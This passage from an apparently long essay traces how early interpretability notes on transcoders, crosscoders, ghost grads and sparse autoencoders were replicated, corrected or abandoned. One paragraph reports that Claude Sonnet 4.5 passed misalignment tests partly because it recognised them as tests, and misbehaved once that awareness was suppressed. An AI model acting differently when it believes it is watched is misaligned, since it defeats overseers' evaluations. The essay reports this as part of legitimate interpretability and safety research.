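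They also checked whether the fixed connections predict which features matter on real text. For one later feature, six of the ten strongest connections were also among the ten largest average contributions. For another, only three were. The fixed connections are therefore only a rough guide to what happens on typical inputs.

Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, and Anthropic's team had both discussed the idea under different names. They had heard the word "transcoder" by word of mouth at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and did not know who coined it. In the paper that followed in June, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), they cited Anthropic's note and a 2023 work by Li and colleagues as having proposed the idea without exploring it. They also thanked Joshua Batson, one of the note's four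 authors, for the discussion that inspired the research.

The outside work was therefore not independent of Anthropic, but the note may not have started it. The idea had been around since at least 2023, and a conversation with Batson, who co-wrote the note, prompted the project. The documents don't show whether he would have had the same conversation if his team had never published the note.

Anthropic's team returned to transcoders in March 2025 to trace circuits in larger models. It chose them over SAEs because they let researchers study direct interactions between features, the same advantage it had pointed out 14 months earlier. It used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of several later ones. This approach has also been criticized. A February 2026 forum post, listed in GreaterWrong's *Transformer Circuits* index, argued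 that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits, meaning circuits that differ from the ones the model uses.

### Crosscoders

On 25 October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues published *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which introduced a tool that learns one dictionary for several layers or models. They labelled the work preliminary and warned that it did not meet the standard of their full papers. One use they suggested was model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning (the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant) to see what has changed.

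For this purpose, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text. Write a for the activations of the base model and b for those of the chat model, with â and b̂ for the reconstructions. Feature i has a single strength fᵢ but two directions, dᵢᴬ in the base model and dᵢᴮ in the chat model. The loss is:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ · (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. If the lengths are about equal, both models have the feature. If the base model's direction has a length near zero, the natural interpretation is that fine-tuning introduced the feature.

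Two days later, outsiders posted *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They had trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version, and they reported replicating the core results. They published the trained crosscoder with practical tips and their code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, which they had adapted from an implementation by Neel Nanda. They called Anthropic's note a "mini-paper" in their first sentence and a paper in their title, so they were already treating it as less preliminary.

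A second replication on the same pair of models followed in November. MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a crosscoder that researchers from Nanda's training stream trained on a mix of chat conversations and web text. A key finding was that some features existed only in the chat model and were highly interpretable. The researchers released a notebook where others could explore the features or try their own prompts.

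Anthropic's *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, then reported that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. This was unexpected, because these are the features that a researcher comparing two models wants to understand.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced a more basic fault to the sparsity penalty, which can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it. For example, suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations but only 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.5. Representing the concept fully in the base model adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only the squared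 error, 0.2² = 0.04. Training will therefore leave it out, and fine-tuning will seem to have created the concept when it only strengthened it.

Nanda, whose code the first replicators had adapted, also co-authored this paper. NeurIPS, the main conference on neural networks, accepted it in 2025, about a year after the original note. Both replications had used the note's method, so they could confirm that it produces chat-only features, but finding out whether those features were new took a different measurement.

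Researchers continued to use the crosscoder after the correction. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used one to follow features as they emerged during training, treating successive snapshots of one model as if they were different models. This was a new use, since Lindsey and colleagues had designed the crosscoder for comparing layers and finished models.

### What the case histories can show

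The link between the note and the later work is clearest for crosscoders, where the replicators named Anthropic's work in their title and rebuilt its method. For SAEs, the outside team reproduced Conjecture's experiments, corrected the loss function and recruited one of the note's authors. Anthropic's team borrowed the MMCS measure and acknowledged that Conjecture had focused on the method first. For transcoders, we mainly have citations and thanks for a conversation. A citation shows that a team knew of earlier work when it wrote its paper, but the team may have found that work after choosing its direction.

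None of this shows how much time the notes saved, because we know when others got their results but not when they would have got them without the notes. Sharkey guessed that the interim report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He may well be right, but he was judging his own work, and the range is so wide that its two ends would justify very different amounts of effort.

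There is good reason to favour the low end for Anthropic, whose team had proposed dictionary learning before Conjecture tried it. Bricken had already written a 2022 paper on autoencoders that learn sparse features, which Conjecture cited in the interim report, so he might have arrived at SAEs anyway. However, the team still had doubts about SAEs in May 2023, and it tried several classical methods before settling on them. If outside evidence helped Bricken persuade his colleagues to use SAEs, it could have saved them some months of work on methods they later abandoned.

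The outside team probably gained more. If it had waited for Anthropic's paper, it would have started in October 2023, but by then it had in fact already finished its own paper. It could also have started from Anthropic's 2022 proposal, though, as Conjecture did.

The value of publishing a result is also separate from the value of publishing it early. Conjecture could have held the report back until April 2023, when its researchers had a better explanation for the language-model results. Among the forum posts that link to the report, the first replication dates from June. Its authors mentioned the promising April update, so they might have started about when they did even if Conjecture had published the report and the update together. In that case the four months' head start made little difference to them, though it may have mattered to people working on the problem privately.

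Private contact makes the publication dates harder to interpret. Bricken read the interim report before it was public, and Nanda had a replication ready when Anthropic's paper came out. Two days is very little time to read a note on crosscoders, write the code, train one on a pair of models and write up the results. The replicators may have been fast, or some of them may have known about the note in advance. If researchers in a small field already tell each other about their work, a public note mostly saves time for people outside that group.

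Even people who follow the field closely can get the order of events wrong. One reader who reviewed Conjecture's post initially described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, although the post had come out ten months before them. After being corrected, the reader apologised and was more impressed with the post. A history based on participants' memories could easily contain the same mistake.

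The biggest limitation is that these three notes were chosen because other people built on them. They can show that early release sometimes works, but not how often, since a note that nobody used leaves no replications or acknowledgements to find. A fairer test would follow every note in a given issue for a few years.

In the May 2023 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic tentatively defined features as the factorisation that takes the least information to write down. Like Conjecture's SAE, this definition had worked on synthetic data, but by October Bricken and colleagues had seen no "compelling signs of life" for it on real data.

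## Early notes that were corrected, and failures that were reported

In a note called "Ghost Grads", published in the 23 January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic described a trick for training SAEs that worked "significantly better" than their previous one. Three months later, their team had stopped using it. The trick was minor, but other researchers tried it publicly, so we can follow what happened to it almost month by month.

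### Ghost grads

The trick deals with dead features, which are features in an SAE's dictionary that never activate. The encoder computes a number z for each feature. The feature's strength is z if z is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). The sparsity penalty pushes z down whenever the feature is active. Once z is negative for every input, the strength is always zero, and slightly changing the feature's weights leaves it at zero. Training makes only slight changes that reduce the loss, so it stops updating the feature. Jermyn and Templeton found that more than half of the features in very large autoencoders could easily be dead.

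That was in spite of the usual remedy, resampling. Every so often during training, the researcher looks for dead features and gives them new weights, aimed at inputs that the live features reconstruct badly. Ghost grads instead adds a term to the loss at every step, in the following way:

1. Run the SAE as usual and find the residual, the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct. Suppose this is (3, 4), which has length 5 and gives a squared error of 25.
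2. Run the SAE again with only the dead features, meaning those that have not activated for two million tokens (words or pieces of words). This time make each strength exp(z), which is positive for any z and grows with it. Suppose the combined output points along (1, 0).
3. Scale this output to half the length of the residual, which gives (2.5, 0).
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and the scaled output: (3 − 2.5)² + (4 − 0)² = 16.25.
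5. Multiply this by 25/16.25, or about 1.54, to match the main reconstruction error.
6. Add the result to the loss.

The new term always equals the main error, 25 in this case, which may seem pointless. But training treats the scaling factors in steps 3 and 5 as fixed numbers, so it still tries to reduce the term by changing what the dead features output. In the example, the output is 2.5 along the first axis and the residual is 3, so stronger dead features would fit better. Training therefore raises z, and once z is above zero for some input the feature is alive again. The output also has nothing along the second axis, where the residual has 4, so training turns the feature that way. The feature should then come back pointing at something the SAE was missing. (If the output were more than 60 degrees away from the residual, a stronger output would fit worse, and training would weaken the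 features while it turned them.)

Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none, and gave results at least as good as resampling did with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the compute required, but they argued that a small autoencoder full of live features was often a better use of compute than a large one with half its features dead.

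The first correction came in the next issue. Anthropic's Tom Conerly reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. Conerly also clarified how confident the team was in ghost grads. They had greatly improved one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in the first experiments, and the team didn't understand well why or when they helped. On 21 March Anthropic listed ghost grads among the earlier tips that its improved training had made unnecessary.

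Google DeepMind had meanwhile run its own tests, and Nanda posted the results on 19 April in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who did this part of the work, found that ghost grads beat doing nothing about dead features but typically did worse than resampling. He differentiated the new loss term and found a likely reason. Step 3 gives the combined output the same length however many dead features there are, so a single dead feature gets the same total push that a thousand would share. He therefore multiplied the term by the share of features that are dead, for example by 0.1 if 10 per cent are. With this change, ghost grads did about as well as resampling on models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters.

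This may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. If the code marks every feature as dead, all the features share the push and none gets too much. Rajamanoharan found that the original recipe worked better the longer he treated all features as dead, up to 100,000 steps, but that doing so made no difference once he had added his correction. Anthropic's January results presumably came from the buggy code. If so, anyone who followed the published instructions exactly built something worse than what Anthropic had tested.

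Rajamanoharan also found that step 5 was hardly needed, and that ghost grads lengthened training by about a quarter or less, because handling data takes up much of that time. Even so, his team saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling. A week later, on 26 April, Anthropic reported that it used neither method, because its new training recipe left less than 1 per cent of features dead.

According to Anthropic, the ghost grads technique it reported in January did improve the team's training process at the time, and other changes later superseded it. That is plausible, but Google DeepMind found the published recipe worse than resampling on a one-layer model too, where Anthropic had seen the big gains. The safest conclusion is that ghost grads made up for faults in a particular training set-up, and that two people couldn't have known this from one set-up.

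Anthropic did well to add a line directly under the title of both the January and February notes, telling readers that its views had changed and pointing them to the March issue. Someone who arrives from an old link will see the line before the recipe. But the line doesn't include the new view, and the March item is only a few sentences long. To learn what was wrong with the recipe, you have to know about Google DeepMind's post.

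### Mistakes that readers found

About a week after the January note, Joseph Bloom, a trainee on the MATS programme, had built on it and released twelve SAEs with about 25,000 features each (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). His previous SAE, with about 50,000 features, had taken 20 hours to train. He had resampled it three times, and each time the loss jumped and took a while to settle. The new SAEs took three hours, and he listed ghost grads first among the reasons.

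By the next day a reader had found a mistake in his code, which applied the ReLU before the exponential. For a dead feature, z is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the exponential outputs 1, whatever the value of z. Training therefore got no signal to raise z, and the main part of the trick had no effect. Bloom ran further tests and concluded that the later layers had few dead features simply because he had made the dictionaries smaller. A correct version reduced the number of dead features further.

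Bloom put two updates at the top of the post and edited the text, although a sentence lower down still credits ghost gradients with the low share of dead features. The SAEs were quite good. When he substituted their output for the real activations, GPT-2's prediction error rose from 3.3 to between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer. People kept using them, and the download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still lists ghost gradients as the method for avoiding dead neurons. In 2026, readers could still browse the first of the twelve SAEs at *0-RES-JB* on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The wrong label does little harm here, since anyone can measure the SAEs directly, but it would mislead someone who took their quality as evidence that ghost gradients work.

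Researchers did not abandon the idea completely. Later in 2024, Anthropic mentioned that outside researchers, Gao and colleagues, had used a variant of ghost grads to prevent dead features in a newer type of SAE.

Stefan Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, had to correct a smaller result. SAEs account for most of the variance in a model's activations, meaning most of the differences between inputs. Some people took this as a sign that the activations are made of sparse features. Heimersheim spent a weekend checking whether a cruder method, k-means clustering, would do as well. K-means sorts the data into a fixed number of groups and replaces each point with the average of its group. It describes each input with one label, whereas an SAE may need dozens of features.

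Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90 per cent of the variance in a small language model, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active features could match it. He warned that he had not vetted the work to the standard of a paper. A reader who tried to reproduce the result got only 60 per cent, then got 72 per cent with Heimersheim's formula and suspected that the formula was wrong. Heimersheim's main error was using a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAE figures. He had also failed to subtract the mean of the data, but this made little difference.

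After the correction, clustering explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. Heimersheim now considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He credited Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen, the two readers who had found the errors, and moved his old figures and text to a comment so that the discussion would still make sense. During that discussion, he also tried clustering on random data and got 70 to 85 per cent. He told readers not to trust this number, because he hadn't checked the code. But if it is roughly right, explaining most of the variance is very weak evidence of how a model represents concepts, whichever method is used.

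Bloom and Heimersheim had published their code, but Anthropic had not published code with its January note and had to find its bug itself.

### Two failures from 2024

Some early notes were negative from the start. In February 2024 Anthropic's team reported that it had failed to cure shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to understate every feature a little. The team replaced the usual sparsity penalty with this one, where f is a feature's strength and A and B are constants:

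penalty = (A/B) · tanh(B · f)

This penalty is close to A · f for a weak feature, as before, but levels off at A/B for a strong one, so understating a strong feature no longer lowers the penalty. The change improved results on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. For a given number of active features, the SAE preserved more of the language model's performance.

But the features were much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than 10 per cent of inputs. The team varied both constants and the design of the autoencoder, but could not fix the problem and dropped the idea. It pointed readers to outside researchers, Wright and Sharkey, who had a more promising fix for shrinkage.

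Two months later Google DeepMind's Lewis Smith reported that he had failed to find a good testing ground for SAEs. Real language models are slow to work with and nobody knows their true features, so he tried models whose features are known. In the simplest toy models, SAEs usually recovered the features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, so those models couldn't be used to test whether such techniques for reviving dead features help. There was also a sharp change when the dictionary reached the right size, and his team had never seen so clean a change in a language model.

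Smith also tried Tracr, a library for turning programs into transformers, and compressed the resulting models so that they would have to use superposition. That failed too, probably because superposition has little benefit for a model with only one task. He wrote all this up to save others the effort. Few journals would have published either of these reports, and either could have saved another group weeks of work, though we don't know whether it did.

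### SAEs against a simpler method

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger failure. They had tested whether SAEs help with a practical task unrelated to interpretability, recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful.

The method to beat was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. With x for the model's activations, it computes:

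score = w · x + b

A researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and a high score means "harmful". An SAE probe is fitted the same way, but uses the strengths of k chosen features in place of x. The team expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar examples, since it can use everything in the activations. But it can also pick up accidental cues, such as punctuation that is common in one set of prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this, so it might do better on unfamiliar prompts.

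Smith and colleagues used activations from one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 from other sources. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests and turned others into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. They kept some of the disguises and innocent versions out of the probes' training data and used them only in the final test.

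The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted them and did well on validation, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

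The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the retrained SAEs. The SAE had therefore lost information that was useful to the probes, mostly on the unfamiliar prompts, where it was supposed to have an advantage.

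SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers cleaned up the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. They might never have noticed the problem without SAEs, so the published gap probably understates the value of SAEs.

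One reader thought the test was unfair. An SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model itself uses, and the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A probe trained on their labels will find their concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good objection, and Smith and colleagues had already said they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here. The probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied. But the team had been ready to count coming close to the probe as a success, and a method that needs a carefully chosen test to show its value is less useful than many people had hoped.

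Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets. Their early results, posted on a forum some months before, looked better for SAEs than the final ones did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative". SAEs had repeatedly seemed to win, but the advantage disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong baseline, meaning a good simple method for comparison. The team could also find faults in datasets about as well without SAEs. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the reversal more credible.

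Smith and colleagues cited this as parallel work, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Other groups also got mixed results. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, while Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The Anthropic team had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a method that made little difference in Google DeepMind's task.

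Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, which no single result would have persuaded them to do. They were worried that SAEs had also done badly in others' tests on steering models and making models forget information, and that clear successes were so hard to find.

The same post contains a new way of training SAEs, which penalises features that are active too often. The method addresses a problem that Anthropic had with its tanh penalty, but Google DeepMind's team had only partly tested it. When a reader asked whether it might merely split one unintelligible feature into several, one of the researchers agreed that this was plausible. The team would probably have checked more if it had been staying with SAEs, but thought it better to release the idea than not. The post still has gaps where the team meant to add links. Leaving a subject is perhaps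 one of the best reasons to release unfinished work, because nobody on the team will finish it.

### One team leaves and another stays

Nine months later, in early December 2025, the Google DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

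In an account of its work on SAEs, which had taken up much of 2024, the team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress as the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The researchers could not learn from better scores what SAEs could be used for, and nobody knew how small the error would have to be. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make a model's activations understandable.

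One of their examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it could tell they were tests. To suppress this awareness, Jack Lindsey's team there computed a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite all the work that had gone into them.

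A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to say in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have done so. The objection has some merit, but the team had already allowed for research driven by curiosity. It recommends exploring freely for a period set in advance, then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. The team aims for two weeks in its own work. That would have been too short for Darwin, but the team accepts that the right length varies.

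Anthropic has continued to use SAEs. In June 2026, its researchers called them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour in its models. The researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for features that were active at the time, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and use those features to monitor other conversations. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company used pairs of contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant features.

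The researchers reported two practical problems with ordinary SAEs. An ordinary SAE describes each token separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of activations to read, and many of the features concern dull matters such as grammar. They therefore developed the SAE that works on the average of a whole turn. If 50 features are active at a time and a turn has 300 tokens, the new SAE reduces the number of activations to read from 15,000 to 50.

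They tried both kinds of SAE on a turn in which the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The new SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. But their published scores only compare one kind of SAE with another, so they don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well, which was Google DeepMind's complaint.

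Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree less than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which is largely how Anthropic uses them. Google DeepMind argues that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

### Did too many people work on SAEs?

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. Researchers had certainly put a lot of work into them. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying how SAEs work. Anthropic had a team working on dictionary learning. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says the field also attracted enormous hype and grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

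Early notes probably contributed to this. They gave newcomers working recipes, open problems and a score to improve. In April 2024 Anthropic's team wrote that it was generally excited by any change that consistently cut the loss by at least 1 per cent. Any group with a few graphics processors could join in, and at least three groups worked on ghost grads. An experiment with a programming contest found that sharing partial solutions narrows the range of methods people try, but for SAEs the only evidence is participants' impressions.

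Finished work had at least as much influence, though. Google DeepMind's team dates its own efforts from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a full paper. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer of two of Google's open models and some layers of a third, because few outsiders could afford to train such a set. The release must have drawn more people to SAEs, and it also supplied the SAEs that failed the test in 2025.

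In the post that gave its 1 per cent rule, Anthropic's team also acknowledged that it had not addressed the fact that a low loss isn't the real goal. Its tanh experiment had already shown that an SAE can score better and be harder to understand. Both warnings were public more than a year and a half before Google DeepMind's team called its choice of measure a mistake.

Evidence for simpler methods had appeared even earlier, but early release can't correct a field's course if researchers are focused on something else. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' report recalled that his group at MATS had studied such methods in the summer of 2023, just as SAEs were becoming popular. They found that linear probes were very good at classification, and that subtracting the average activations of one class from those of another worked better for steering a model. They posted this on a forum, but otherwise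 it appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. In hindsight, he thought it should have received more attention.

One argument for early release is that it also helped researchers leave a line of work. Google DeepMind's team thought the pieces in its March 2025 report were a poor fit for a paper. Without a habit of publishing such pieces, the team might have changed direction quietly and left others to repeat its experiments. Instead, it published the report, and the forum's moderators promoted it to a wider audience, partly because it contained negative results. People argued about it at length.

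That is a real benefit, but it came late. The report appeared 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The decisive experiment needed only an SAE, some labelled prompts and a simple classifier, so someone could have run a version of it in early 2024. We also don't know how many people outside Google DeepMind changed their plans because of the report.

How much the results should have changed people's views of SAEs depends on what they had expected. Sam Marks, a researcher who commented on the report, had always treated SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering, loosely connected to the model's workings. He thought that vague, approximate knowledge of a model could already be useful, so he had less to revise. But he agreed that many people had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and that they probably did have to change their minds.

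## How unreviewed interpretability results are checked and found

Suppose a team posts ten features from a language model, each with a label and snippets of text that fit it. If Marks is right that SAEs are a fancy kind of clustering, the features might describe the text the model read rather than anything the model does with it. Reading the snippets more carefully wouldn't show which, because the post would look the same either way.

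Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Anthropic's January 2024 list of features from an eight-layer model largely stopped after the second step, as early notes often do.

Interpretability results are hard to test because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with, and networks solve problems in ways people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looked for a fish detector in such a model could easily find one, and the label would fit almost every picture even if the detector was partly responding to fingers.

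In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list other ways to go wrong. Researchers may show only their best examples, or rely on correlations without changing anything inside the model. They may interpret the features of a single SAE, although another SAE trained from a different random start can learn different ones. A feature may also miss some cases of the concept it seems to stand for, and readers can't notice these if they see only the texts on which the feature fires.

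### Interpretable features in a random network

One way to judge a good-looking result is to run the same method on something meaningless. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
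- a model with random numbers for all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

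They trained SAEs on layers of each version and drew 100 features at random from each SAE, so nobody could pick the best ones. As in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature. It then read passages with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked words were the right ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

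For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Sixteen sample features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and five from the control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, which makes these scores less useful for large models.

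The features help to explain this. One feature in a fully randomised model fired on the word "Christian" regardless of its meaning. Llama's explanation mentioned proper nouns and words "often related to religion or technology", but two of the three strongest examples were about Hans Christian Andersen.

A random network can do this because the text already has a sparse structure, in which any given word is rare. Write z for a long list of strengths that are mostly zero, and D for the table of directions that turns them into activations, so that x = Dz. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, its output is:

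x′ = Wx = (WD)z

The sparse list z stays the same and the directions change from D to WD, so an SAE can still find it. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve the sparse structure and may add to it, but they couldn't tell which effect matters more in a transformer.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

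H = −Σ pₜ · log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "Christian" has an H of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an H of log 4. H rose in the later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Some of the trained model's features were spread across many tokens and still easy to explain. One, which scored 0.96, seems to respond to house numbers in street addresses, whatever the number is.

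An average can easily hide such features. Suppose 90 of the 100 sampled features respond to single words and score 0.9 in both models. The other ten respond to sophisticated concepts in the trained model and score 0.9, but are junk in the random model and score 0.6. The averages are then 0.90 and 0.87, which look about equal on a chart.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A second method of scoring the explanations gave similar results, but they tested one family of models on one collection of text, and used several random seeds only for the smallest model. Their result is a reason for caution about what an average score can show, which matters for early notes because such scores are often the main evidence.

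*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test that left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE, for example by fixing its feature directions at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored slightly lower on classification with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly higher on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). When the researchers allowed small adjustments to the random directions, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones.

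The same researchers tried four current SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Heimersheim's clustering experiment had already suggested that explained variance is weak evidence, and here the results could be checked directly against the true features.

The tests used to check results also need to be checked. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of measures for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He repeated measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the known truth on synthetic data, and checked whether the scores distinguished earlier from later stages of training. Two of the measures failed more than one of these checks, and he advises against using them at all.

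A random baseline is therefore one of the most useful things an early note can include, and it often takes little compute. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour on a single graphics processor for each version of the 160-million-parameter model, but about 70 hours for each version of the largest model. A team that works on small models has little reason to leave the baseline out.

### Who checks the notes now

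The earliest check comes from people outside the team who read a draft. They know the subject and can point out a missing experiment while it is still easy to add, but they usually see only the text and plots the team gives them. For example, Bricken commented on a draft of Conjecture's interim report, but the report still went out with an awkwardly scaled sparsity penalty. Smith noticed the problem later, while training SAEs himself.

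Anthropic publishes comments next to its papers, so the next reader of a paper will find any objections there. Some comments arrive long after the paper does, and the team worried that nobody would see these, so in January 2024 it added a digest of recent comments to *Circuits Updates*. However, the comments cover the papers, which have already had the most checking. The January digest listed comments on *Towards Monosemanticity* but none on the team's short notes.

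Forum comments are much faster, and they suit small, specific errors, like the ones readers found in Bloom's code and Heimersheim's formula. Sometimes a commenter does new research. Lan and colleagues describe a LessWrong comment about a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences about two people. The commenter applied a stricter test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but was unsure what the numbers meant. Lan and colleagues think someone has probably answered the question since, and would like the answer recorded alongside the comment.

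Nobody is obliged to comment, though, so silence under a post might mean that experts agreed with it or that none of them read it. Comments may also appear somewhere other than under the post. When the random-transformer study first came out, someone asked for a simple explanation in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply passed on the view, which several interpretability researchers had posted on Twitter, that the results were valid but that the scoring method partly explained them. Marks had also pointed out on Twitter that people had already done the experiment at least three times. Anyone who read only the preprint would have missed this quick, well-informed criticism.

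Replications in later updates can catch errors that readers can't see in the text, as happened when Google DeepMind reran ghost grads. They are the strongest of the informal checks but also take the most work, so researchers tend to replicate results they want to use. Outsiders can't repeat work on Anthropic's private models. A replication that copies the original method also copies its faults, as both crosscoder replications did.

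Conference referees have to read the whole paper, and the authors have to answer them. Workshops do the same, though their review is usually less demanding. The random-transformer study, which also went through peer review, was first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. By the time it was presented in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, its title was *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title makes a narrower claim, about the scores rather than the SAEs, which is closer to what the experiment supports. The referees may have asked for the change, or the authors may have learned from the argument online, but readers waited about a year for it. Referees also rarely rerun experiments, and most lab notes are never sent to referees.

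### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues think these checks are too scattered. Their main example concerns small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. Two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), studied the same mechanism and reached contradictory conclusions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) then showed that each paper was partly right, but that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

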